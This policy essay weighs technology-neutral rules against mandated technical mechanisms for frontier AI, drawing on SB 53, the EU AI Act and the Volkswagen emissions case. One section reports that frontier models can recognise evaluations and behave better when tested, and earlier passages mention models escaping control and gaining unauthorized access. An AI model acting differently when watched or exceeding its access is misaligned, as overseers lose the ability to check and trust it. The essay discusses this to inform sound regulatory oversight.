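# Should Frontier AI Rules Mandate Specific Technical Mechanisms or Stay Technology Neutral?

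## What technology neutrality means and what the alternative is

Technology neutrality is the principle that a law should state an aim or a function without requiring or favouring a particular technology. The alternative is a mechanism mandate, which requires firms to build in or use a specific kind of device or procedure. Regulators of pollution, car safety and mobile telephony have chosen between the two for decades. Legislators now face the same choice for the most capable AI models. The mechanisms they could mandate include event logs, controls built into chips and tests that a model must pass before release.

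### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The category changes as models improve, so it is awkward to write into a statute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of leading AI companies, includes any general-purpose model or system whose performance is at most a year behind the best. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier models by capability, with no threshold for model size or computation. If a law used either definition, a developer could not be sure before training whether it would cover the finished model.

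Most statutes therefore count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The model must also be a "foundation model", which the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) describes as trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Illinois has copied both figures, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and its act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's amended RAISE Act.

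The European Union mixes the two methods. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model falls into the strictest class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so they have no fixed figure, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out. All these laws use compute as a proxy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what someone can measure.

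Legislators want rules for these models because the models might cause extreme harm. SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under the statute, a model might do this by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

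Some of this was speculation when the bill passed. A year later, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, cited models that had found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. They also write that AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench a policy that does not work, while a late one may leave people exposed. Deciding how much a rule should say about technical means is largely a matter of managing these two risks.

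### Three things people mean by neutrality

Technology neutrality became a guiding principle of European telecommunications law in 2002, when the EU told regulators that their rules should, as far as possible, neither impose nor favour a particular type of technology. In *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015), the lawyer Winston Maxwell and the economist Marc Bourreau distinguish three meanings of the term. Their classification is the most useful one for the AI debate because a rule can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

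In one sense of technology neutrality, a rule meant to prevent harm should specify the outcome and let firms choose how to reach it. A limit on radio interference is neutral in this sense if it states how much interference a transmitter may cause and lets the operator pick the transmission standard. European mobile licences have worked roughly this way since a 2009 reform. But the engineers who divide up the radio spectrum still set channel widths and the gaps between users with some technology in mind, so they have already made much of the choice that the licence leaves to the operator.

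**The same principles should apply whatever technology a firm uses.** Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, is neutral in this sense: the agency can apply it to a business model nobody had thought of when Congress wrote it. The EU's 2002 telecoms framework was meant to be neutral in the same way, and put telephone, cable and mobile networks under a single competition test. But regulators applying the test often chose remedies that fitted only one kind of network. For instance, they could make the owner of a copper telephone network open its lines to rivals without imposing that duty on other networks.

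**No steering of the market.** The state should not use regulation to push an industry toward a technology or market structure that officials prefer. Europe deliberately departed from this idea in the 1990s when it chose the GSM standard for mobile phones, because policymakers wanted a single European market for handsets and services that worked across borders. A safety rule that requires a particular type of valve in a chemical plant can dictate the means without trying to steer the market, since the regulator may have no view about who should sell valves or how the industry should develop.

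Maxwell and Bourreau accept that these ideas overlap, because a regulator can impose a technology both to prevent harm and to shape a market. Other writers define neutrality differently. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) read the EU's 2002 wording chiefly as a limit on the state, under which regulation may influence a market but the market decides which technologies succeed. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a think-tank paper supported by Amazon, Microsoft and others, combine the first two ideas as "non-discrimination" and add another, that a law should be able to survive technical change without constant amendment. Durability is better treated as a reason for wanting neutrality than as part of its meaning. Whether neutral rules last longer can be checked against the record, and including durability in the definition would assume the answer.

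People have criticized the slogan of technology neutrality for nearly as long as they have used it. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, examined it for a book that critiqued common "policy one-liners" about information technology. Koops surveyed the policies that invoked the principle and applied it to three areas of law: electronic signatures, the constitutional secrecy of communications, and the misuse of devices in cybercrime and copy protection. Koops concluded that neutrality is a matter of degree. Legislation should be abstract enough to last but concrete enough to give people legal certainty, and the right balance depends on factors such as how turbulent the technology is and how urgently people need that certainty.

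In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) complained that advocates use the term "in a number of divergent senses" and asked whether neutrality is really an unquestionable good. Reed's later work distinguished a way of drafting from a goal, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. The way of drafting, "technology indifference", means trying to word a rule so that it applies equally well to an activity whatever tools people use for it. The goal is that the law should not discriminate between technologies and should keep working as new ones appear. A rule can be worded this way and still fail to achieve the goal, as the copper-line remedies show.

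The term is still ambiguous. Ojanen's article about the EU AI Act, *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, describes the principle as both a ban on favouring or disfavouring any technology and a focus on effects and functions, which combines at least two of the ideas. Someone who attacks a logging mandate as "not neutral" might be objecting that it dictates a method, that it burdens AI agents but not ordinary software, or that it gives business to the firms that sell logging tools. Each objection needs different evidence and a separate answer.

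### Design, performance and management-based rules

The AI debate is mostly about the first idea, results versus means, for which scholars of regulation have more exact terms. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage at which they intervene in a firm's activity. A firm plans, then acts, and its actions have outputs, some of which harm other people.

A design standard regulates the firm's actions by specifying what it must install or which steps it must follow, such as building a pipeline from a particular grade of steel. A mechanism mandate is a design standard. A performance standard regulates the firm's output by setting a result it must reach, such as a limit on sulfur dioxide emissions, and leaves the choice of equipment to the firm. A management-based rule regulates the firm's planning. The firm must study its own risks, write a plan for controlling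 them, follow the plan and keep records, but the regulator prescribes neither the equipment nor a measurable level of safety.

Food safety shows how a management-based rule works. For most of the twentieth century, US inspectors checked meat plants largely by looking at carcasses and smelling them, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry firms to analyse their own production. Each firm had to identify where contamination could enter, pick the points where it could control the hazard, choose its own limit for each point, monitor those limits, and say what it would do when a reading exceeded one. Inspectors could read the plan and the records and take their own samples. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits cases where firms differ a good deal and the harm is hard for a regulator to measure directly.

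SB 53 follows the same pattern. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the company handles ten listed matters, including the security of its unreleased models, its response to serious incidents and the capability thresholds it uses, which the statute leaves to the developer.

Everyday labels blur these categories. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter from a study of safety rules in dangerous industries, observes that "prescriptive" has become a pejorative term for design standards, although management-based rules are also prescriptive, since they tell a firm how to manage itself. Some professionals even call management-based rules "performance-based". The chapter instead classifies rules by whether they prescribe means or ends, and by whether they target a single link in the chain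 that leads to harm or the whole problem. Design standards prescribe means for a single link, performance standards prescribe ends for a single link, and management-based rules prescribe means for the whole problem. Lawyers call the fourth type, which demands only the final outcome, a general duty. An example is the duty of US employers to keep workplaces free of recognized serious hazards.

### One duty at four levels

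An AI agent is a model that acts through other software, often over many steps. It can read messages, search files, fill in forms and make payments. When something goes wrong, people will want to know what the agent did. Legislators could address this in law in at least four ways. The wording and figures below are invented for illustration.

| Kind of rule | What the law would say | What an inspector would check |
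|---|---|---|
| General duty | A developer shall keep its AI agents accountable. | Whether, after an incident, the developer's conduct was good enough |
| Management-based rule | A developer shall write, follow and document a plan for recording and reviewing what its agents do, and shall revise it every year. | Whether the plan covers the required topics and staff follow it |
| Performance standard | For two years after any session, a developer shall be able to produce within 72 hours a complete and accurate account of each action the agent took, what prompted it and who had authorized it. | Whether the developer can do this for sessions the inspector picks |
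| Design standard | A developer shall record every call an agent makes to other software as a JSON entry with the time, model version and user account, and shall keep the entries for two years. | Whether the files exist, in that format, for that period |

Suppose a company's purchasing agent receives a fraudulent email that appears to come from a supplier and gives new bank details. The agent changes the supplier's record in the accounting program and pays an invoice. Investigators want to know where the agent got the account number, whether anyone approved the change, and whether the agent had permission to make it.

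Under the general duty, the developer and the regulator would first argue over what "accountable" means. The developer may say it was accountable because it refunded the customer and fixed the fault. The regulator may say that nobody can be accountable for events they cannot explain. A court could well agree with the regulator, but nobody will know until it rules, and by then the evidence may be gone.

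Under the management-based rule, the developer produces its plan. Perhaps the plan required a record of every payment but did not mention changes to supplier details. If staff followed it, the developer may have complied and still be unable to reconstruct the fraud. The regulator could then argue only that the plan was inadequate, and the strength of that argument depends on how fully the law specifies what a plan must contain.

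The performance standard requires the developer to be able to account for the change. It may use logs, screen recordings, snapshots of the accounting system or a method not yet invented. Running the agent again would probably not be enough, because a model can respond differently on a second run and the inbox will have changed. This standard shifts the difficulty to the inspector, who has to judge whether an account is complete. The inspector can check a payment against bank records, but may have nothing to compare the account with when the agent read a file without altering it.

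The design standard is the easiest to inspect, because an inspector only has to open the files and check for the required fields. But suppose this agent changed the bank details by clicking and typing in the accounting program's on-screen interface, and the law's definition of a "call to other software" did not cover that. The developer would have kept every record the law required, but none of them would include the change to the bank details.

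A rule can be precise without being technology-specific. The 72 hours and two years in the table's performance standard are exact, but neither commits anyone to a technology. A rule can also be technology-specific but vague. For example, "use appropriate watermarking" names a technique but barely specifies what it must achieve. Legislators can therefore provide some certainty without prescribing a mechanism, although a number is of little use if nobody can tell whether a developer has met it.

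The kind of rule also doesn't settle the other two questions about neutrality. Any of the four duties would violate the idea of one rulebook if it applied to agents built on language models but exempted older software that pays invoices automatically. The JSON requirement would steer the market, even unintentionally, if only a few vendors' tools could produce the right entries.

Statutes seldom fit a single category. A rule may require protective equipment, which is a means, and also require that the equipment pass a fire test, which is an end. In a 2003 passage quoted by the Mercatus Center, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead place rules on a spectrum from pure design standards to pure performance standards, with most falling in between depending on how much discretion they leave.

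### A law about AI is already specific

No frontier AI statute can be neutral in every sense, because it targets a particular technology. Meyers and colleagues concede that lawmakers singled out AI for special supervision simply by passing the EU AI Act. They do not think this is a fault in itself, since neutrality allows different treatment where there is an objective reason for it, such as a difference in risk.

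SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers harm from a frontier model but not the same harm from other tools. A statute that applied the same rules to all technologies would forbid reckless help with a biological weapon whether the help came from a model, a textbook or a consultant. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes neutral regulation this way, as the regulation of activities and consequences, and contrasts it with EU legislation on genetically modified crops, which applies to crops altered with one technique, recombinant DNA. A frontier law with a compute threshold resembles the crop legislation because it selects its targets by how developers made them.

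A law can specify exactly whom it covers but leave open how they comply, though, and the American state laws do this. SB 53 uses an exact technical figure to decide who is covered, and then lets large developers write their own safety frameworks. Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), a study of the California, New York and Illinois acts, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That argument is about developers' duties and doesn't depend on how the law decides who is covered. Saying that a frontier AI law "should be technology neutral" therefore settles very little, because legislators have already chosen which technology to regulate. The remaining question is how much they should tell developers about how to keep it safe.

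## The case for technology-neutral rules

The case for letting developers choose how to comply rests on five claims. Lawmakers cannot forecast how a technology will develop. They are slow to amend a statute that turns out to be wrong. A rule that names a mechanism keeps today's design in use after better ones appear. Established firms lobby for the mechanism they already own. Tools that do the same job deserve the same legal treatment. Some people who accept these claims think existing law can handle AI with almost no additions, while others want a statute that sets general duties and a regulator that fills in the details.

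### What lawmakers can know

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, bases the claim about forecasting on the economist Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem". Lawmakers need scientific knowledge, which experts can in principle supply, but they also need knowledge of particular circumstances, which is scattered among millions of people who often do not know their own preferences until they have to choose. To write detailed rules for self-driving cars, for instance, a legislature would have to understand the limits of cameras, radar and lidar, as well as how drivers in each town treat traffic norms, how bad the local roads are, and how much risk people there will accept for convenience. More data does not solve this, because some of the information does not exist yet. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, points out that after a century of interest scientists still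 disagree about whether moderate drinking is good for people, and doubts that legislators will do better with generative AI.

The knowledge problem is a good reason to leave the choice of safeguards open, but a weaker reason to leave the aim out of the law. A legislature needs no local knowledge to conclude that models should not help terrorists build biological weapons, but it does not know which safeguard will prevent this in the models of two years from now.

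Bad forecasts would matter less if lawmakers could quickly correct the rules based on them. In the US, agencies write many of the detailed rules, and Dickinson draws on the legal scholar Thomas McGarity's account of how that process "ossified". Required analyses and reviews piled up until agency lawyers were drafting rules with future lawsuits in mind, and agencies began to avoid making rules at all. Legislatures are no quicker. Meyers and colleagues call six months "an eternity" in AI and note that legislatures lack the time to revisit a law that often.

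Dickinson's main example of a law that aged badly is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 to catch hackers who broke into sensitive systems, chiefly the government's, and in 1996 extended it to practically any machine connected to the internet. The Act punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access". Once office computers became common, that phrase could plausibly cover an employee who checked personal email against company policy. Lower courts disagreed about what the phrase meant for years, until the Supreme Court narrowed it in a 6–3 decision in 2021.

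This is good evidence against hasty lawmaking but weak support for neutral drafting. The Act named no mechanism, and it went wrong because its wording was vague enough to cover conduct nobody had in mind in 1986. Neutral statutes risk such vagueness more often than specific ones do.

### Lock-in and lobbying

Maxwell and Bourreau warn that a regulator who sets a design standard is choosing a technology, and that this choice can quickly go out of date and shut out competing solutions. Suppose a law requires a particular kind of filter that screens a model's answers for weapons advice. Developers buy it, vendors improve it and inspectors learn to test it. Then a research group finds a way to train the dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether. A developer that adopts the new method still has to run the filter, so most developers will not pay for both. The new method therefore never builds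 up the record of use that might persuade legislators to amend the law. To judge how often real mandates have this effect, we have to look at the history of electronic signatures and mobile telephony.

Dickinson tells a similar story about elevators. Courts at first handled elevator accidents under the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. Legislatures then added rules about rope strength, brake design and operators. Minnesota required licensed attendants in cities of more than 50,000 people, which suited the elevator operators' union, and New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning. Both rules look silly now. But Dickinson's footnotes also mention statutes that required safety clutches and automatic doors, which modern elevators still have. The rules that aged worst were about who could operate an elevator, and Dickinson does not show that the equipment rules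 hindered technical progress.

The claim about lobbying comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A new rule may be worth a lot to a regulated firm and almost nothing to any single voter, so the firm has far more reason to lobby. Dickinson thinks AI makes this worse because officials depend on the companies for technical advice. A leading company can describe its own practices as "best practice", knowing that rivals with different systems or less money will struggle to copy them.

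Dickinson illustrates this with the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy property developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators rushed to pass their own law to head it off, relying partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. Large companies could absorb the compliance costs more easily than small ones. Dickinson grants that the law expanded people's rights and that this could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith. But the example fits the argument poorly, because by Dickinson's account the industry got what it wanted through vague definitions and exceptions, which are at least as easy to slip into a neutral statute as into a specific one. A mechanism mandate gives companies a different reason to lobby, since a firm that already owns the mechanism gets a head start and perhaps a captive market.

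### The same rule for the same conduct

The argument for equal treatment is partly about fairness. Dickinson observes that taking someone's property by force is equally wrong whether the thief uses a sword or a 3D-printed gun, and applies the same reasoning to false statements by chatbots. ChatGPT once asserted, wrongly, that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. US defamation law has never required the defendant to have written the words, so such a case is less new than it looks. The defendant must have published a false and damaging statement with at least some carelessness. In 1983 a Georgia court applied this standard to a telephone directory that had misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear".

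Dickinson concludes from examples like these that legal change in response to new technology should be "rare, modest, and general". Courts should handle most problems under the existing law of negligence, defective products, contract and fraud. Innovation should go ahead by default, and legal responses "should come after the harm, not before the idea". On this view, even California's SB 53, which lets developers write their own safety frameworks, would need a special justification, because it creates new duties for one technology before anyone has proved an injury.

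Dickinson admits that some AI accidents will strain this system. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that does not exist, investigators may be unable to say whether the cause was the code, the training data or an interaction between parts. One answer is to leave the loss with whoever suffers it and let people insure themselves. Another is strict liability, which makes the manufacturer pay without proof of fault. Courts can also presume carelessness when that kind of accident rarely happens without it. In 2013 a California federal court let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars proceed even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the precise software bug.

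Dickinson also argues that regulators who approve products in advance have lopsided incentives. Everyone can see that the US Food and Drug Administration is at fault if it approves a harmful drug, but nobody can identify the patients who died because it delayed a good one. This is a serious objection to any deployment gate, but it assumes that the harm from a bad release is limited enough for delay to be the worse error over time.

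### What free choice saves and what checking costs

The economic argument for neutrality is that firms differ, so a single mandated method will suit some of them poorly. In an invented example, two firms, A and B, must make their models safer, and mechanisms M and N would work equally well for both. M costs A 10 and B 3, while N costs A 4 and B 8. If the law mandates M, the firms together pay 13. If they can choose, A picks N and B picks M, and they pay 7 for the same safety.

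But someone has to check that they have done it. An inspector who knows which mechanism to expect can use the same short test everywhere, at a cost of, say, 0.5 per firm. If firms choose their own methods, the inspector has to understand each one and judge whether it works, which might cost 4 per firm.

| Rule | Firm A pays | Firm B pays | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate M | 10 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
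| Mandate N | 4 | 8 | 1 | 13 |
| Free choice | 4 | 3 | 8 | 15 |

The ranking reverses, and free choice becomes the most expensive rule. It costs less than a mandate for M only if checking costs less than 3.5 per firm. Maxwell and Bourreau likewise think performance standards are generally better for innovation and efficiency, but may be unsuitable where compliance is hard to verify and the danger is great, as in nuclear power plants.

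In the example, mandating N is cheapest, but the legislature would need to know both firms' costs to discover this, and each firm has a reason to exaggerate. Firm A will lobby for N and firm B for M. Suppose that a year later someone invents a mechanism that is just as safe and costs each firm only 2. The total cost falls to 12 under free choice, even with the expensive checking, but stays at 14 under a mandate for M until the legislature changes the rule. Neutral rules therefore work best where methods improve quickly and outsiders can check cheaply whether a method works. Methods in frontier AI do improve quickly, but whether outsiders can check them cheaply depends on the risk.

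### Neutrality about who does what

Meyers and colleagues are more moderate than Dickinson. They accept that AI needs its own statute, but want that statute to define terms by function, specify the required results, and leave the details to independent regulators who can revise their guidance. They would let a legislature single out a technology if its risks differ, if firms could too easily game a general rule, or if a general rule would be too hard to administer. They add that small firms may find general rules harder to apply than specific ones, because someone has to work out what a general rule requires.

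Their most original idea is "value-chain neutrality". A law can avoid naming any technique and still assume that an industry divides its work in a particular way. The EU AI Act assumes a value chain with three main roles: a company trains a general-purpose model, another builds a system on it, and a deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, uses the system. Each role has its own duties, and a company has to know which role it has.

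Many AI products no longer fit the Act. A firm may combine several models, some of them modified from others, and send each query to whichever will answer it best. Online platforms distribute models they did not make, with more than 1,700 in Microsoft's catalogue alone, but the Act specifies little about what such platforms must do. Agents fit worst, because the same agent might book a flight and then sort job applications, moving from a lightly regulated use to a high-risk one, and because much of the danger depends on the permissions its user has given it.

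Telecoms law has had this problem before. The EU's 2002 framework defined a communications "service" mainly by whether it carried signals over a network. According to Meyers and colleagues, internet calling services, which ran on other companies' networks, fell outside the definition. Traditional phone companies therefore had duties that their new rivals did not, although customers used both to make calls. The phone companies complained until a later code removed the distinction.

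Meyers and colleagues would still make one party mainly responsible before a product goes on sale, so that several companies don't repeat the same compliance work. After that, every company in the chain would have to share the information that others need to meet their duties and to deal with accidents quickly. This would make it harder for a model developer and a product maker to blame each other while the harm continues. But a duty shared by every company is hard to enforce against any one of them. Meyers and colleagues note that the Act does not specify what happens to a company that withholds information, and they ask for clearer enforcement.

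Amazon, Microsoft, TCS and the Belgian telecoms regulator IBPT gave the paper "support and/or input", though CERRE, the think tank that published it, says none of them is responsible for its contents. Amazon and Microsoft both run model platforms and would benefit from looser rules. But the proposed duty on every company to share information would also apply to those platforms, so the proposal does not simply serve its sponsors.

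### The 2023 dispute over general-purpose models

The European Commission originally designed the AI Act around uses. An AI tool for hiring or policing would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the bill was still before the legislature, EU negotiators began to add duties for the developers of general-purpose models, also called foundation models, regardless of how the models were used.

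In September 2023, 15 industry associations led by CCIA Europe (2023) urged EU AI Act negotiators to regulate only high-risk applications of these models and "not the underlying technology as such". They called the positions of Parliament and the member states a major departure from the Act's "technology-neutral approach". DIGITALEUROPE and national trade associations (2023) asked that the law not treat all software without an intended purpose as high-risk. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) also said that the proposals ignored the complexity of the value chain.

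That November France, Germany and Italy, the three largest EU countries, circulated an informal paper that opposed statutory regulation of foundation models, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). They preferred "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for an interim period. The paper proposed no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Developers would have to produce model cards, short documents describing a model. TechInformed quoted the governments' main reason, that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such".

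Researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and elsewhere had argued the opposite in a brief that the Mozilla Foundation published with the support of 57 signatories. They wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI throughout its life cycle. The Commission's draft would not have classed a system designed without a specific use as high-risk, so the original developers of tools like ChatGPT would have been exempt from several requirements.

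The final Act kept the duties for models. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most capable models have further obligations, such as testing and incident reporting. DOT Europe (2023), which represents internet companies, said it was disappointed by the "significant departure" from a risk-based law.

### Opposing a mechanism or opposing a duty

Critics of neutrality suspect that it is often a cover for opposing any duty at all, and the 2023 dispute gives them some evidence. The negotiators were arguing about whether model developers should have binding duties of their own, not whether every developer should install the same device. The claims about forecasting and lock-in concern the choice of means, so they did not settle the dispute. A government that objected only to prescribed methods could have proposed a required result, with a penalty for missing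 it, but France, Germany and Italy proposed codes without initial penalties. France and Germany were also home to two model developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

The governments' position had some logic, because the same model can write birthday cards or screen job applicants, and it is reasonable to regulate the second use more strictly. But some of the harms that worry legislators do not depend on an application. If thieves steal a model's weights, or a model breaks out of the developer's test environment, there may be no product and no deployer to regulate. Exempting model developers is also not neutral, because it leaves the duties with companies further down the value chain, which may be unable to inspect or repair the model they bought.

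### Liability after the harm

Another objection to the strong form of neutrality, which relies on general law, is that courts award damages only after someone has been hurt. Dickinson accepts this and considers it an advantage, because judges then know what went wrong. Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, since they expect to pay for them. Liability may be enough for car crashes and defamation.

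Liability is much less likely to be enough for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer with $5 billion in assets can spend $100 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth $500 million to society. But the most the developer can lose is $5 billion, so the safeguard is worth only $50 million to its owners, and they have a financial reason not to buy it. Strict liability spares victims from having to prove fault, but it does not raise the limit set by the company's wealth. Case-by-case law also develops only as cases arise, and with a disaster of this size the aim is to prevent even the first one.

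A legislature could answer this objection without naming a mechanism by requiring developers to keep the risk of such a disaster below a stated level and fining those that exceed it, whether or not anyone has been hurt. But an inspector would then have to judge whether a developer had kept the risk that low, for an event that has never happened and a model that few outsiders understand.

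## The case for prescribing mechanisms

A rule that sets an outcome works only if someone can check whether firms have achieved it. For some of the worst risks from frontier models, nobody can do this reliably, so supporters of mechanism mandates would rather require something an inspector can see. Their standard example of a failed outcome rule comes from diesel engines.

### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

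A limit on exhaust emissions is a typical performance standard. A carmaker may meet it by changing the fuel mixture, building a lighter car or fitting pollution controls. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks the result with a laboratory test, and Volkswagen found a way to pass it without meeting the limit.

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the barometric pressure, according to the agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. When the readings matched the official test procedure, the software turned the emissions controls fully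 on. In normal driving it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which help form harmful ozone.

Volkswagen got away with this for nearly seven years. Regulators discovered it only because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road (Coglianese, *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, The Regulatory Review). In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty (U.S. Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*, 2017).

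The EPA could have anticipated this, because makers of heavy truck engines had done much the same thing in the 1990s, as Coglianese and Nash (2017) describe in *The Law of the Test*. Their engines had to pass a laboratory test that measured emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. The engines passed, but after some time on the open road their onboard computers switched to settings that saved fuel and polluted more. The trucks released more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths, according to Coglianese and Nash's research summary, *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. The manufacturers settled for $83 million. Coglianese and Nash conclude that a performance standard can only be as effective as the test behind it, and that the freedom it gives firms also lets them look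 for ways around the test.

Firms can also pass a test honestly and still miss its purpose. US regulators first tested air bags with dummies the size of an average man. Manufacturers designed the bags for a body of that size, and the bags killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, in The Regulatory Review, describes a similar problem with child-resistant medicine bottles. The bottles kept children out, but many adults also struggled to open them, and left them open afterward. Regulators eventually improved both tests. A test of whether a model refuses to help with weapons could have the same kind of gap. If every question were short and in English, a developer could train the model to refuse those questions, and the regulator would learn little about how it handles requests in Korean or requests spread over a long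 conversation.

The Volkswagen case is stronger evidence against trusting a test than for mandating a device. The cars already had pollution controls, so a law that merely required the equipment would not have caught the cheating. But Volkswagen's software broke another rule, the Clean Air Act's ban on "defeat devices", which bypass or disable emissions controls. The ban applies to a vehicle's design, regardless of its test results. The current regulation for heavy-duty vehicles, eCFR's *Prohibition of defeat devices*, states the ban in one sentence and lets the agency test any vehicle or order its maker to do so. US emissions law therefore already combined a required outcome with a rule about mechanisms, but detecting the violation still required testing the cars on the road.

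### Models that can recognise a test

Developers and outside researchers reported during 2025 and 2026 that frontier models can often distinguish evaluations from ordinary use. Some models' written reasoning has included remarks that a scenario looked artificial, and some models behave better when they appear to have detected a test. The AI case is more awkward than the diesel one because Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that detected the test, whereas a model can learn to do this in training without anyone intending it.

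A ban on defeat devices would be hard to apply to AI models. Investigators would probably find no separate piece of code responsible, and perhaps nobody who had meant to deceive them. If a law required a model to refuse dangerous requests in 99.9% of test cases, a model could meet that requirement but refuse much less often in ordinary use, without the regulator or the developer knowing.

In the diesel case, the remedy was to measure the cars on the road. The equivalent for AI is to examine how models behave in ordinary use, which requires records of that use. This is a good argument for mandating a mechanism, since a regulator cannot examine records that a developer never kept. But it doesn't support every mandate equally. A deployment gate, which makes a release conditional on something such as a passed test, is also a mandated procedure. If the gate depends on how the model behaves in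 an evaluation, it has the same weakness as the performance standard.

### Harms too rare to measure

Some outcomes are hard to measure even when nobody is gaming the test. Hemenway's *Performance VS Design Standards* (1980), a report for the US National Bureau of Standards, examined why regulators did not use performance standards more often. Maxwell and Bourreau base their doubts about performance standards for nuclear plants on this report.

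An inspector can measure a car's exhaust directly but cannot measure a reactor's chance of melting down by watching it, because even a plant with an unacceptably high chance of disaster will get through most years without one. Buildings have a milder version of this problem, since a wall that will rot in ten years may look sound when inspected. According to Coglianese, New Zealand's performance-based building regulation contributed to a crisis involving up to nearly 90,000 leaky and mouldy buildings.

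Many years without a catastrophe could be weak evidence that frontier AI models meet a legal limit on risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a law caps the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe at one in 1,000 per year. If every model were exactly at the cap, the probability of getting through *n* model-years without a catastrophe would be 0.999^*n*, which falls to 5% only when *n* reaches about 3,000. With ten models in use, an inspector would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident, from the record alone, that the models were within the limit. A model ten times as dangerous as the law allows would still have a 99% chance of getting through any given year without a catastrophe.

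The inspector could instead check for particular safeguards. In a nuclear plant, these include a containment building and backup power for the cooling pumps. At an AI developer, they might include controls on who can copy a model's weights. The inspector can confirm this year that such safeguards are present, although their presence doesn't prove that the risk is below one in 1,000.

Nuclear regulation also offers an argument against prescribing mechanisms. Wildavsky and Nichols warned in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that safety systems may interfere with one another, and that adding more of them often fails to make a plant safer. A legislature that mandates another AI safeguard after each incident could make the same mistake.

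Parts of the nuclear industry have since tried to move away from prescribed designs. The Licensing Modernization Project's *Introduction to Implementation and Assessment of Safety* is part of an effort to develop performance-based requirements for advanced reactors not cooled by ordinary water. The utility Southern Company leads the effort, and the US Department of Energy partly funds it. But nuclear engineers can estimate a plant's risk by combining the failure rates of its pumps, valves and power supplies. Frontier developers have no comparable figures for the parts of a model, so for now AI is closer to Hemenway's example than modern reactors are.

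### Certainty for firms

Maxwell and Bourreau observe that companies can easily understand a rule that requires a certain component. Under a performance standard, they may have to guess which technology will produce the required result. Meyers and colleagues also note that this is harder for small companies. If they guess wrong, they may have to pay for both the safeguard and a fine.

The argument is weaker for frontier AI than for most industries, because few frontier developers are small, and SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for large ones. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) agree that specific rules give developers more certainty, but they favor starting with broad principles, partly because they assume frontier developers can handle some uncertainty. Certainty matters more to the small firms that adapt these models or build agents on them.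 A legislature could also give small firms most of the benefit without requiring a specific mechanism. Maxwell and Bourreau note that some neutral regulations list examples of technologies that satisfy the rule but leave firms free to use others.

### Laws that need revisiting

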